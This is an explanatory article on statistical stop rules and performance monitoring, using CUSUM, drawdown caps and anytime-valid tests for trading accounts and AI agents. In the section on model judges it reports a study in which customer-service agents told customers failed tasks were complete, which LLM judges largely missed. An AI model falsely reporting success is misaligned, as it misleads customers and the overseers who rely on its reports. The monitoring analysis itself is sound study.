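The example account's daily volatility is 1.01%, so its 60-day average return has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

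1.01% / √60 ≈ 0.13%

The healthy and failing averages, +0.063% and −0.063% a day, are therefore only about one standard error apart. Suppose the owner sets the minimum at −0.14% a day, a loss of about 8.4% over the window. The healthy account's average is below this minimum on about 6% of days, compared with about 28% for the failing account once the window contains only faulty days.

Consecutive 60-day windows share 59 days, so the healthy account's days below the minimum cluster. By a rough estimate, the healthy account trips the floor about once a year, and a failing account takes about 100 trading days to trip it.

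### Window length and noise

A longer window reduces noise but responds more slowly. The table shows this trade-off for a floor set at zero return, halfway between the two averages.

| Window | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio | Chance that a healthy account is below zero | Days after a fault until the expected average reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 3.5 | 39% | 10 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 31% | 30 |
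| 1 year | 1.0 | 16% | 126 |
| 3 years | 0.6 | 4% | 378 |

A three-year window separates the two accounts fairly well, but it takes a year and a half to respond.

A floor on the Sharpe ratio has the same problem. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far a measured ratio can be from the true one. A common version of the result, for a record of T years, is

standard error ≈ √((1 + SR² / 2) / T)

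For a ratio of 1 over three years, this gives a standard error of √(1.5 / 3) ≈ 0.71, the figure of about 0.7 mentioned earlier. This is conservative because the formula treats each year as a single observation. With daily returns, the ratio per day is 0.063, so the SR² / 2 term almost disappears and the standard error falls to about 0.58. Even then, the 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 2.1, so a ratio of 1 over three years doesn't rule out a strategy with no edge.

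Extreme days add a little to this error. A lecture published by QWAFAFEW (2017), an association of quantitative investors, adjusts the formula for lopsided and extreme returns. For the short-volatility style that Landolfi simulated, the adjustment raises the three-year error only from 0.58 to 0.61. Dependence between returns can matter more. Lo warns that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not, in general, give the correct annual ratio.

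### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A rolling window discards each result after n days, however informative it was. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, has no fixed window. It keeps a running score of the evidence that performance has worsened, and returns to zero whenever the evidence points the other way. The owner chooses three numbers:

- **The shift, δ:** the fall in average performance that the rule should detect, in standard deviations of a single result.
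- **The reference value, k:** the point halfway between the healthy and the faulty average.
- **The threshold, h:** the score at which the rule trips.

If x is the day's return divided by daily volatility, the update is

new score = max(0, old score + δ × (k − x))

The score rises when a return is below the reference value and falls when it is above. Before any reset, the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the returns are for a faulty account than for a healthy one.

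For the example account, a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1 to −1 lowers the average daily return by 2 / √252 ≈ 0.126 daily standard deviations. The reference value is zero, the midpoint between the two averages. Each 1% loss therefore adds about 0.125 to the score, and each 1% gain subtracts the same amount.

| Day | Return | Change in evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6% | −0.075 | 0 |
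| 2 | −1.2% | +0.150 | 0.150 |
| 3 | −0.8% | +0.100 | 0.250 |
| 4 | +1.0% | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | +1.4% | −0.175 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.0% | +0.250 | 0.250 |

The resets on days 1 and 5 prevent a healthy account from building up credit. Without them, a strategy that had done well for two years could lose money for a long time before the score rose above zero.

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Its theoretical support came later and depends on a particular definition of "best". As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no rule with a given false-trip rate has the shortest average delay for every starting date of the fault. Gary Lorden therefore judged each rule by its average delay in the worst case, with the least favourable starting date and the least favourable results before it. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the smallest worst-case delay when false trips are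 very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it achieves the minimum exactly (Chronopoulou and Fellouris, 2011, *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*).

The proof assumes independent results and known distributions before and after the fault, but an owner rarely knows how bad a future fault will be. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) therefore estimates the average result after a fault from a limited number of recent results.

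### Detection times for the example account

If the score moves continuously, two formulas give CUSUM's average times:

time to a false trip = (e^h − h − 1) / I

time to detection = (e^(−h) + h − 1) / I

Here I = δ² / 2 is the average evidence that one faulty day adds. Chronopoulou and Fellouris derive both expressions. *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model* (Hadjiliadis and Poor, 2007) uses the same function in other units and also studies a pair of CUSUMs that detect changes in either direction. The CUSUM that detects improvements can be useful too, because a sudden improvement sometimes comes from a broken scorer or a bad price feed.

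For the example account, I is 0.126² / 2 ≈ 0.0079 a day. Suppose the owner tolerates one false trip per decade, or 2,520 trading days. Then e^h − h − 1 must equal 2,520 × 0.0079 ≈ 20, which gives h ≈ 3.19. The average time to detection is

(0.04 + 3.19 − 1) / 0.0079 ≈ 280 trading days

An account that loses 16% a year loses about 18% of its starting capital in that time. More frequent false trips allow faster detection:

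| Average time between false trips | Threshold h | Trading days to detection | Average loss before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.50 | 92 | 5.8% |
| 2 years | 1.94 | 136 | 8.6% |
| 5 years | 2.61 | 212 | 13.5% |
| 10 years | 3.19 | 281 | 17.8% |

These delays assume that the score is zero when the fault begins, which is the worst case. Checking only at each close makes both times slightly longer, and a slightly lower threshold corrects for that.

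At one false trip a year, CUSUM takes about 92 days to detect the fault, while the 60-day floor takes roughly 100. The gain is small because a 60-day window happens to suit a fault of this size.

The 15% drawdown cap does as well as CUSUM because both measure drawdown. With a reference value of zero, CUSUM adds up losses and resets at each new high, so its score is the drawdown in different units. A threshold of 3.19 corresponds to a drawdown of 25.5%, and a threshold of 1.50 to a drawdown of 12%. An owner who already has a drawdown cap gains nothing by adding this version of CUSUM.

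The two rules differ when the owner wants to detect a milder fault. To detect a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0, the CUSUM uses half the healthy average as its reference value, so its score rises slowly when the account stands still. At one false trip per decade, it detects the fault in 2.43 years on average, only about 4% sooner than the equivalent drawdown cap, which takes 2.54 years. The account breaks even on average during that time, but the owner misses about 39% in expected gains.

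Slow traders can't easily avoid these delays. Detection time depends on how far the annual Sharpe ratio falls, and checking prices more often doesn't shorten it much. Minute-by-minute prices improve the estimate of volatility, but the total return over a year still depends only on the first and last values. A strategy that trades once a month would make about 13 more trades before a CUSUM set to allow one false trip per decade detected the fault.

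Fast trading helps only if many independent trades raise the Sharpe ratio. If a strategy's ratio falls from 5 to −5, the same calculation gives about 26 trading days. A slow trader who can't afford to lose 18% has to accept more false trips or hold smaller positions.

Real accounts also trip the floor more often than the formulas predict. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the next day's, a threshold meant for one false trip per decade produces one about every six years. Overestimating the Sharpe ratio also makes false trips more frequent. If the true ratio is 0.42, one standard error below the owner's estimate of 1, the rule trips about every four years even though nothing has changed.

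### Fund managers: 40 months instead of 40 years

Investors who hire fund managers face the same question with even weaker evidence. They often measure skill with the information ratio, which is like a Sharpe ratio but uses the return above a benchmark, such as a share index. In 2003, Thomas Philips, Emmanuel Yashchin and David Stein showed that CUSUM can detect in 40 months that a manager is merely matching the benchmark, and can detect underperformance sooner. People often claim that it takes 40 years to tell whether a manager beats the benchmark.

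The 40-year and 40-month figures are less comparable than they look because they tolerate different rates of error. A manager with an information ratio of 0.32 needs about 40 years to reach two standard errors, since 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2, and a test that strict rarely credits an unskilled manager with skill. The formulas above give a 40-month delay in detecting a fall in the ratio from 0.5 to 0 if the investor accepts a false alarm about every seven years. Much of the gain in speed therefore comes from tolerating more mistakes, which is reasonable if an alarm leads only to a closer look.

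Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) applies the method to US and global share funds between 1993 and 2020. It treats a ratio in the top quarter of a manager's peers as good and one in the bottom quarter as bad, and sets the reference value halfway between them. It bases the threshold on the chance that a good manager's score is above it on any one date, not the chance that the score ever reaches it. If that chance is set at 5%, the threshold on the scale used here is 3.0, and the healthy example account would cross it about once every eight years.

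Over the next three years, 52.8% of the flagged managers failed to improve, so dropping all of them would have been right only slightly more often than a coin toss. The full method first removes the effect of investment style from each manager's results. It then recommends keeping a manager who has outperformed similar managers if that group has a good long-term record but has recently lagged the wider market. These checks raised accuracy to 59.5%. No one outside the research team has tested the method, and the published results don't show whether the researchers designed the checks before looking at the data they tested them on.

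### Success rates are easier to monitor

An agent's success rate is usually much easier to monitor than a trading return, because a serious fault changes it more relative to its normal variation. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of its tasks and a fault lowers this to 85%. In a window of 100 tasks, the healthy agent has a 1.1% chance of falling below a 90% floor, and the faulty one has a 90% chance. Distinguishing the two example trading accounts that reliably takes a window of at least several years.

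For CUSUM, one task's result has a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.22 when the agent is healthy. A fall of 0.10 is therefore a shift of 0.46 standard deviations, and I is 0.46² / 2 ≈ 0.105 a task. At one false trip per 10,000 tasks, h is 6.97 and detection takes

(6.97 − 1) / 0.105 ≈ 57 tasks

The formula is slightly optimistic here because a faulty agent's results vary more than a healthy agent's. The exact score, which accounts for this, adds ln(0.15 / 0.05) ≈ 1.10 for each failure and subtracts ln(0.95 / 0.85) ≈ 0.11 for each success. This is the decaying counter from the section on consecutive failures, expressed in different units, since a failure again counts about ten times as much as a success.

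| Tasks between false trips | Detection, simple formula | Detection, exact score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 tasks | about 45 tasks |
| 10,000 | 57 tasks | about 75 tasks |
| 100,000 | 78 tasks | about 105 tasks |

The counter for five failures in a row took about 15,500 tasks to trip. During the 75 tasks in the middle row, the agent fails about 11 times, roughly seven more than usual. An agent that handles 200 tasks an hour would trip the floor within half an hour, but one that completes two tasks a week would take about nine months.

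### Checking after every result

An ordinary statistical test is valid for a single check at a time chosen in advance. If an owner runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of ten equal batches of results, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit. A monitor that runs after every task therefore needs a threshold designed for repeated checking.

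*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends monitoring a deployed language model as a process over time, and suggests "anytime-valid" methods, whose guarantees hold however often the owner looks and whenever the owner decides to stop. A simple one works like a bet that the agent is unhealthy. The software starts with an imaginary dollar, multiplies it by 3 after each failure (0.15 / 0.05) and by 0.895 after each success (0.85 / 0.95), and trips if the total reaches 20 dollars. While the agent is healthy, the expected total stays at one dollar, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20.

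If the agent is faulty from the start, this test trips after about 45 tasks. It takes much longer if the fault comes later. After 1,000 healthy tasks, the total is typically a tiny fraction of a cent, and a faulty agent then needs more than 750 tasks to bring it up to 20 dollars.

CUSUM avoids the problem by never letting the total fall below one dollar, but it loses the lifetime guarantee. Chronopoulou and Fellouris note that CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. As a compromise, the owner can restart the anytime-valid test every 1,000 tasks, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in each block.

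All these calculations need a reliable model of healthy behaviour. Xie notes that an agent's results often depend on one another, because earlier answers and user feedback shape later requests. One confused conversation can produce ten failures with a single cause. Scoring each conversation once, instead of every reply, removes much of this dependence but gives the monitor fewer results.

### When scores arrive late

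A trading account shows its profit or loss immediately, but the outcome of an agent's work may take weeks to appear. If customers have 14 days to dispute a refund, a floor based on disputes lags by at least 14 days. An agent that handles ten refunds a day needs another 7.5 days to complete the 75 tasks in the earlier example, so detection takes about three weeks in total.

Late results can also bias the average, because failures can show up sooner than successes. A complaint may come within hours, but a success is confirmed only after the 14 days have passed. A floor that uses only settled cases would therefore make the latest refunds look worse than they are, and counting every open case as a success would make them look better. The owner can avoid both errors by scoring each day's refunds together once their 14 days are over.

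Some monitors avoid waiting for results by measuring the agent's behaviour instead. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to track how unusual several signals are while the agent works. Its tests covered only four of the many ways an agent can fail, all introduced deliberately and verifiable by software.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a case where such signals fail. Three language models kept track of budgets, stock levels and similar records over 100-turn conversations while answering questions of constant difficulty. When the models saw their full history, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. Measures that didn't require the correct answers were little help in detecting this. Logical coherence and agreement between repeated answers fell much less than accuracy did, and the similarity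 of the models' reasoning rose. A model that has recorded a wrong stock level can keep reasoning consistently from it.

Şenol also applied CUSUM and four other detectors, after setting their thresholds on conversations without a planned change. None warned reliably across the models, and a single 100-turn conversation was long enough to reveal only very large drops. The models were small or old by current standards, so stronger ones may lose track less often.

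### When another model does the scoring

Developers often have a second language model judge whether an agent completed its task, but the judge can make the same mistake as the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 recorded customer-service sessions in which software had checked the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 sessions, and in 36% of those they told the customer the task was done.

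Five judge models were barely able to distinguish these false successes from real ones, with a best AUROC of 0.65 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They tended to rate a session as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple word-frequency classifier, trained on sessions with known outcomes, reached 0.83. The judges dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

To see how judging errors affect a floor, suppose again that an agent's true success rate falls from 95% to 85%, and that the floor trips falsely once per 10,000 tasks.

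| Scoring | Measured failure rate, healthy | Measured failure rate, faulty | Tasks to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome correct | 5% | 15% | about 75 |
| Judge misses 45% of failures | 2.75% | 8.25% | about 125 |
| Judge also rejects 10% of successes | 12.25% | 16.75% | about 400 |

The judge in the last row agrees with the true outcome on about 88% of the healthy agent's tasks, which many developers would consider good. But detection takes more than five times as long because the judge's mistakes hide most of the change.

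If the judge's model changes, the measured success rate can shift even if the agent stays the same. The owner can check for this by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of old tasks.

Checking the result directly is better where possible. In two of Advani's three customer-service domains, false successes made up 45% and 47% of failures. In the third, telecom support, a simulated customer could verify whether the fix had worked, and the share was 3%. The domains differ in other ways too, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

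### How Claude's answers got worse for weeks

A decline in the quality of Claude's responses in August 2025 shows how hard the problem is even for a company with millions of users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping bugs. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs, one of which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August caused the routing error to affect many more requests, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

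Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation until late in the month, when Anthropic began to investigate. It released a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. According to Anthropic, its tests missed the decline partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

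A CUSUM calculation shows roughly how hard the misrouting was to detect in its early stage. Suppose 5% of normal requests failed, every misrouted request failed, and the company tolerated one false trip per million scored requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the failure rate would rise only to 5.8%, and detection would take about 9,000 scored requests. With 16% misrouted, it would take about 75. If the error had caused only a tenth of the misrouted requests to fail, detection in the early stage would have taken more than 200,000 scored requests. A large service handles that many requests quickly, but its operators rarely know which answers were wrong.

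The fault also affected users unevenly. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing. An average over all traffic dilutes such a fault. Setting a separate floor for each group of servers would allow misrouted requests to be compared with correctly routed ones. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which detects these errors without needing a long record of results.

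A similar decline followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one accidentally deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, and one instructed the model to write less. The changes affected different users at different times, and at first neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public.

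The instruction to write less passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed that it lowered one score by 3%. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, each version would have to attempt about 1,500 tasks for the difference to reach two standard errors, or fewer if both attempt the same tasks.

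## Whether stopping improves results

Owners use stop conditions to earn more, by leaving a strategy before it loses more, and to limit the damage from a fault. Most research concerns the first purpose and compares an investment with and without a stop on historical or simulated prices. These tests don't include faults such as runaway programs or mistaken transfers, so a stop that lowers the average return in them can still be worth having as insurance.

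### The stopping premium

Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, study a rolling performance floor with an automatic restart. The rule has three settings: a loss threshold, a window and a re-entry threshold. If these are 8%, 60 days and zero, the investor sells everything once the last 60 daily returns add up to a loss of more than 8%, holds a safe asset, and buys back after the first day without a loss.

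Results with and without the rule differ only while the investor is out of the market. Kaminski and Lo call the average difference the stopping premium:

stopping premium = p × (safe return − strategy's average return while stopped)

Here p is the share of time the investor spends stopped. If returns are independent, past losses don't help predict future returns, so the strategy's average return while the investor is stopped is the same as at any other time. The premium is then negative for any strategy that earns more than the safe asset.

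For example, a rule that keeps the healthy example account out of the market 10% of the time lowers its average return from 16% to 14.4% a year. Volatility falls only to about 15.2%, so the Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to 0.95. Always trading at 90% of the usual size would also earn 14.4%, but volatility would fall to 14.4% and the Sharpe ratio would stay at 1.

### Momentum and changes of regime

A stop can raise returns if losses tend to continue. Let ρ be the correlation between one period's return and the next. The last return before a stop is typically about one standard deviation below average, and a fraction ρ of that shortfall carries over to the next period. Stopping therefore pays, approximately, if

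ρ ≥ Sharpe ratio per period

For the example account, the daily Sharpe ratio is about 0.063. If ρ is negative, losses tend to reverse, and the stop makes the investor miss the rebound.

*Stop the Losses!*, an article by the asset manager Research Affiliates in Advisor Perspectives, tested this condition on 900 simulated strategies with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.025. Stops barely changed returns when ρ was also 0.025, helped when ρ was higher and hurt when it was lower.

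However, this kind of momentum fades quickly. With ρ = 0.1, the example account's expected return on the day after such a shortfall is 0.063% − 0.101% = −0.038%. A day later it is back to +0.053%, so staying out for a second day costs more than the first day saved. Under Kaminski and Lo's rule, the account can buy back in after one good day, but a drawdown cap that requires a two-week wait for a person's review gives up many days of normal gains.

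Longer stops need longer-lasting trouble. Kaminski and Lo also consider a strategy that switches between a good state with average return μ₁ and a bad state with average return μ₂. Stopping pays if the share of stopped time that falls in the bad state is at least

(μ₁ − safe return) / (μ₁ − μ₂)

For an account that switches between +16% and −16% a year, with a safe return of zero, the required share is 50%. If the strategy loses its edge and earns nothing, rather than losing 16%, the required share is 100%, so a stop can at best break even on average return.

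When Kaminski and Lo fitted this model to S&P 500 futures (contracts that track the US stock index), the futures gained 22.3% a year in the good state and lost 39.0% a year in the bad one. If the safe return is zero, at least 36% of the stopped time must fall in the bad state for stopping to improve returns. The futures' average return of 7.3% implies that the bad state lasted about a quarter of the time, so stopping at random would reduce returns, but a moderately accurate rule would not.

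### Tests on market prices

Kaminski and Lo tested their rule, which moved money from S&P 500 futures into US Treasury note futures after a loss, on daily prices from January 1993 to November 2011. They tried windows from 3 days to more than two years and loss thresholds from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations.

Rules with short windows mostly had negative premiums. Rules that measured returns over a month or longer did better, and some had positive premiums. In one monthly version, the stop added 1.5 percentage points to the annual return and cut volatility by 5 points. Kaminski and Lo report a Sharpe ratio gain of up to 20%, but these changes in return and volatility would raise the ratio from 0.37 to about 0.61, a gain of more than 60%.

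The test is weak evidence for a stop that moves into cash. Kaminski and Lo found that bonds tended to do well after long losses in shares, so part of the gain may come from owning bonds. The period also included two long falls in the US stock market, in 2000–2002 and 2007–2009, which favour slow stops.

These calculations also leave out trading costs. *Stop-loss strategies with serial correlation, regime switching, and transaction costs* (Lo and Remorov, 2017) includes them and tests stops on a large sample of US shares. Tight stops did worse than holding the shares, mainly because of trading costs. Some stops slightly reduced the risk of large losses.

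CXO Advisory's *Stop-losses on Stock Positions in Depth* summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 1964 to 2014. Wide stops based on ten-day returns had lower raw returns than holding, but did about as well after adjusting for risk. Two other results help explain why tight stops failed. The gap between buying and selling prices often widened sharply in a crash, when the stops had to sell. Waiting a day before selling improved the results of tight stops because prices partly rebounded in the meantime.

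The study's simulations used a trading cost of 0.2% each way. Suppose the healthy example account sells a 100,000-dollar position whenever its daily limit trips at the close, and buys it back one trading day later. At that rate, each false trip costs 400 dollars in trading and about 63 dollars in missed gains.

| Daily loss limit | False trips a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | about $140 |
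| 2% | 5 | about $2,300 |
| 1% | 32 | about $15,000 |

The 1% limit uses up nearly all of the account's average gain of 16,000 dollars. (It trips 32 times a year here and not 37, as in the earlier table, because the account can't trip on the days it sits out.)

### Newer studies of stops and drawdown rules

More recent work also finds that tight stops reduce returns. CFA Institute's *Why Tight Stop-Losses Often Hurt Investors* (2026) simulated 500 investors who began trading the S&P 500 at random dates between 2000 and 2005. Returns fell sharply when the stop was too tight but only gradually when it was wider than the best setting. All 500 traded the same index, so their results are far from independent. Even so, the pattern suggests that an owner who is unsure of the right threshold should choose a wider one.

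Varma goes further in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, arguing that drawdown rules usually hurt results. The article summarises a November 2025 study of dozens of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) over nearly three decades. The rules rarely helped, and repeated small losses could add up to more than a single large loss. For example, an investor who sells after a 10% fall, buys back at the original price and sells again after an 11% fall has lost about 20%, while someone who held the fund until it recovered again has lost nothing.

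Varma also tested pairs of funds, where the investor bets that one will outperform the other. Drawdown rules seemed to help over the pairs' full history, but most pairs earned very little, so the rules were mainly limiting losses on trades that the investor had no good reason to hold. The benefit largely disappeared in periods when there was a reason for the trade. This fits the stopping premium, since stopping a strategy that earns nothing forgoes no return. Similarly, an owner who doubts that a new trading agent has any edge would expect to lose little return by stopping it.

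An Advisor Perspectives article tested stops on a strategy that combined twelve portfolios of shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. Over 25 years, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93 without stops. After costs, no stop setting improved its return or its Sharpe ratio, and the tightest stops made the ratio negative when they closed the whole position. Wider stops that closed only half the position reduced performance only slightly.

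The same stops did improve other measures of risk. Every setting made returns less lopsided towards large losses, and all but the tightest generally reduced the maximum drawdown. The effect on drawdowns was less consistent in a second strategy, which followed price trends in 71 markets. Stops helped that strategy in the crash of March 2020 but made no net difference in April 2025, when it missed a quick rebound after being stopped out.

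### When a manager can lose skill

Van Hemert and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about drawdown rules, but they study when to replace a fund manager. A replacement can earn a return too, so dismissing a good manager by mistake costs less than moving the money into cash would. In the formula for the stopping premium, the new manager's expected return replaces the safe return.

*Strategic Risk Management* (2021), a book that includes a version of this work, describes two errors: replacing a good manager (Type I) and keeping a bad one (Type II). A Type II error costs more the longer it lasts, so a rule's speed matters as well as its accuracy. Bailey and López de Prado estimate that Type I errors cost a large firm tens of millions of dollars a year.

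The choice between a total-return rule and a drawdown rule depends on whether managers' skill can change. If skill is constant, total return is usually the better guide because it uses the whole record. In the normal model, the order of returns then carries no information about skill, so a drawdown rule, which depends on that order, discards useful evidence. If managers can lose their skill, old gains become misleading and a drawdown rule works better.

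Suppose the example account earns 16,000 dollars a year for three years and then starts losing 16,000 a year. A 15,000-dollar limit on total loss takes almost four years to trip, because the account first has to lose its 48,000 dollars of profit. The 15% drawdown cap trips after about six months on average if the account is at its high when it starts to fail.

Van Hemert and colleagues' results come from simulated returns, as LeCompte points out. They show which rule to use if managers lose their skill, but not how often real managers do. Some evidence from real funds suggests that drawdowns carry information about skill. Yan and Riley (2022) found in *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows* that funds with strong past results and relatively small drawdowns went on to earn 2.40% a year more than their risk explained. This supports using drawdowns to choose between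 funds, but it doesn't show whether investors should leave a fund after a fall.

The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore compatible. Tests on a broad share index study an investment that has usually recovered, while a simulation of failing managers assumes that some never will. For one account, the answer depends on how common failure is. The 15% cap stops 87% of failing example accounts in their first year and 32% of healthy ones. If a failing account stays that way, the expected return after a trip is:

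| Share of accounts that are failing | Chance that a tripped account is failing | Expected yearly return if it keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | +12.0% |
| 10% | 23% | +8.6% |
| 27% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 73% | −7.4% |

A permanent halt raises the expected return only if more than about 27% of such accounts are failing. A failure rate that high would be a pessimistic assumption for a well-tested strategy, but it seems reasonable for AI trading agents like those in Barton and colleagues' fleets, where only about one in six made money.

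Cutting the position in half is a compromise between waiting and replacing the manager. According to *Strategic Risk Management*, it generally lowers expected returns unless the investor takes more risk elsewhere. The exceptions are when the manager is destroying value, in which case full replacement makes more sense, and when returns have very strong momentum.

### What protection against a fault is worth

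An owner can compare the cost of false trips with the loss that a stop prevents. The runaway program that loses 1,000 dollars a minute would empty the example account in 100 minutes if nobody noticed, whereas a 3% daily limit stops it after a loss of about 3,000 dollars. The limit has to check the account all day, which doubles its false trips and raises their cost to about 280 dollars a year. Since the limit saves about 97,000 dollars per runaway, it pays for itself if the owner expects one more often than once in about 350 years.

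Tightening the limit to 2% would cost another 4,300 dollars a year and save only 1,000 dollars more per runaway, so it would pay off only if the owner expected more than four runaways a year. A limit therefore doesn't have to be tight to protect against a fast fault, and a wide one costs a healthy account very little.

### Stopping an AI agent

Stopping an agent that does other work forfeits the useful tasks it would have completed. Suppose each completed task is worth one dollar and each failure costs five. An agent that succeeds at 95% of its tasks earns an average of 70 cents a task. If a fault lowers its success rate to 85%, it still earns 10 cents, so halting it loses money unless the halt leads to a repair. If each failure costs ten dollars, the healthy agent earns 45 cents a task and the faulty one loses 65 cents.

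By Kaminski and Lo's formula, stopping the agent in the ten-dollar case is worthwhile if at least 41% of the stopped time falls during a fault. But the formula assumes stopping doesn't affect how long the bad state lasts. A bad market can end on its own, while an agent with a wrong setting or a corrupted record usually keeps failing until someone fixes it, as happened when Claude's requests were misrouted.

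Suppose the agent handles 200 tasks an hour and a person needs one hour to review a trip. A false trip then costs 90 dollars of useful work. A fault that runs unnoticed for a 12-hour night costs 1,560 dollars, so stopping early pays even if only one trip in eighteen is genuine. If a healthy agent that trips in the evening has to wait until morning for review, a false trip costs 1,080 dollars, and about two trips in five have to be genuine for stopping to pay. False trips cost less if a person or an older version of the agent can take over during the halt, as they do when an investor has a replacement manager ready.

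Some faults, such as an outage at a data provider, clear up without a repair. For these, a short pause followed by a trial call loses less work than halting until a person intervenes.

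## Combining the layers

Owners usually let any single layer stop the system. This suits layers that detect different failures, because a runaway program may trip only the daily loss limit, while a broken tool may trip only the failed-call counter. But every new layer adds its own false trips.

### Adding up the false trips

If any layer can stop the system, a healthy system stops at most as often as the sum of its layers' false-trip rates. The total can be lower because two layers sometimes trip on the same day and cause only one stop. The earlier sections give these rates for the healthy example account:

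| Layer | Setting | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily loss limit | 3%, checked at the close | 0.30 |
| Losing-day counter | five in a row | 3.3 |
| Drawdown cap | 15% | about 0.5 |
| Performance floor | −0.14% a day over 60 days | about 1 |
| All four | | at most 5.1 |

The drawdown cap's rate assumes that the owner restarts the account with a new high-water mark after each trip. The true total is between 3.3 false trips a year, which is the counter's rate, and 5.1. At the upper end, an owner with ten such accounts could face a false trip almost every week.

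The losing-day counter causes nearly two thirds of the total. Replacing the performance floor with a CUSUM set to one false trip per decade would remove only 0.9 trips a year. Requiring eight losing days instead of five lengthens the counter's average healthy wait from 77 days to

(0.475⁻⁸ − 1) / 0.525 ≈ 733 days

That is about one false trip every three years, and it brings the total down to 2.1 a year. A failing account then takes about 363 days to trip the counter, up from 51. The delay matters little to the owner because five losing days were poor evidence of a fault.

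When factory engineers add rules to a control chart, false alarms also become more frequent. According to Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules*, the basic rule, which flags any point more than three standard deviations from the average, gives a false alarm once in 370 observations. A rule that flags seven points in a row on the same side of the average gives one about every 127 observations by itself, and the two rules together give one about every 95.

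### A budget for false trips

An owner can also decide how many false trips to tolerate in total, then choose thresholds to fit. Engineers do something similar in chemical plants. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains that the industry's safety standard requires a maximum false-trip rate for each automatic safety function. Frequent false trips make operators distrust a safeguard and bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error.

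Some thresholds can't be adjusted. If the owner in the example won't let the account fall more than 15% below its high-water mark, the drawdown cap uses up 0.5 of the false trips budgeted per year. The rest of the budget should go to the layers where allowing one more false trip saves the most money.

Suppose a layer uses CUSUM and trips falsely λ times a day. When false trips are rare, its detection delay in days is about

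(ln(I / λ) − 1) / I

As before, I is the average evidence that one faulty day adds. If the fault occurs f times a year and each day of delay costs c dollars, the yearly cost of delay is f × c times this expression. Raising λ slightly reduces that cost at a rate of

f × c / (I × λ)

If this figure is higher for one layer than for another, the owner gains by moving some of the budget to the layer with the higher figure, which lowers that figure. The best division makes the figures equal, so each layer's share of the budget is proportional to f × c / I.

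Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks a day and normally fails 5% of them. One fault raises the failure rate to 15%, causing ten extra failures a day, and another raises it to 8%, causing three. The daily evidence is about 10.5 for the large fault and 0.95 for the small one. If the faults are equally common, the rule for the small fault should get about 77% of the false-trip budget. The large fault causes more failures per day, but it is so easy to detect that allowing more false trips hardly speeds up detection.

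With a budget of one false trip a year, the example account might use these settings:

| Layer | Setting | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily loss limit | 3.2%, checked all day | 0.30 |
| Failure counter | five failed calls in a row to one tool | under 0.01 |
| Drawdown cap | 15% | about 0.5 |
| Performance floor | warning only | 0 |
| Stale-price rule | set from the feed's own record | 0.2 |

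The counter's trip rate is calculated for 100 calls a day, each with an independent 5% chance of failing. If failures cluster as described earlier, the same counter would trip about 40 times a year.

### Layers that trip and fail together

Layers that use the same profit figure tend to trip together. If the example account loses 15% over 60 days, both the performance floor and the drawdown cap trip, and the second trip adds almost no evidence. This overlap keeps the combined rate of false stops below the sum of the layers' individual rates, but four overlapping layers also provide less protection than four independent ones would.

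A more serious problem is that all the layers can fail to trip for the same reason, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to the root cause. If the account's balance feed freezes, the freeze is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that all four rules read the same feed.

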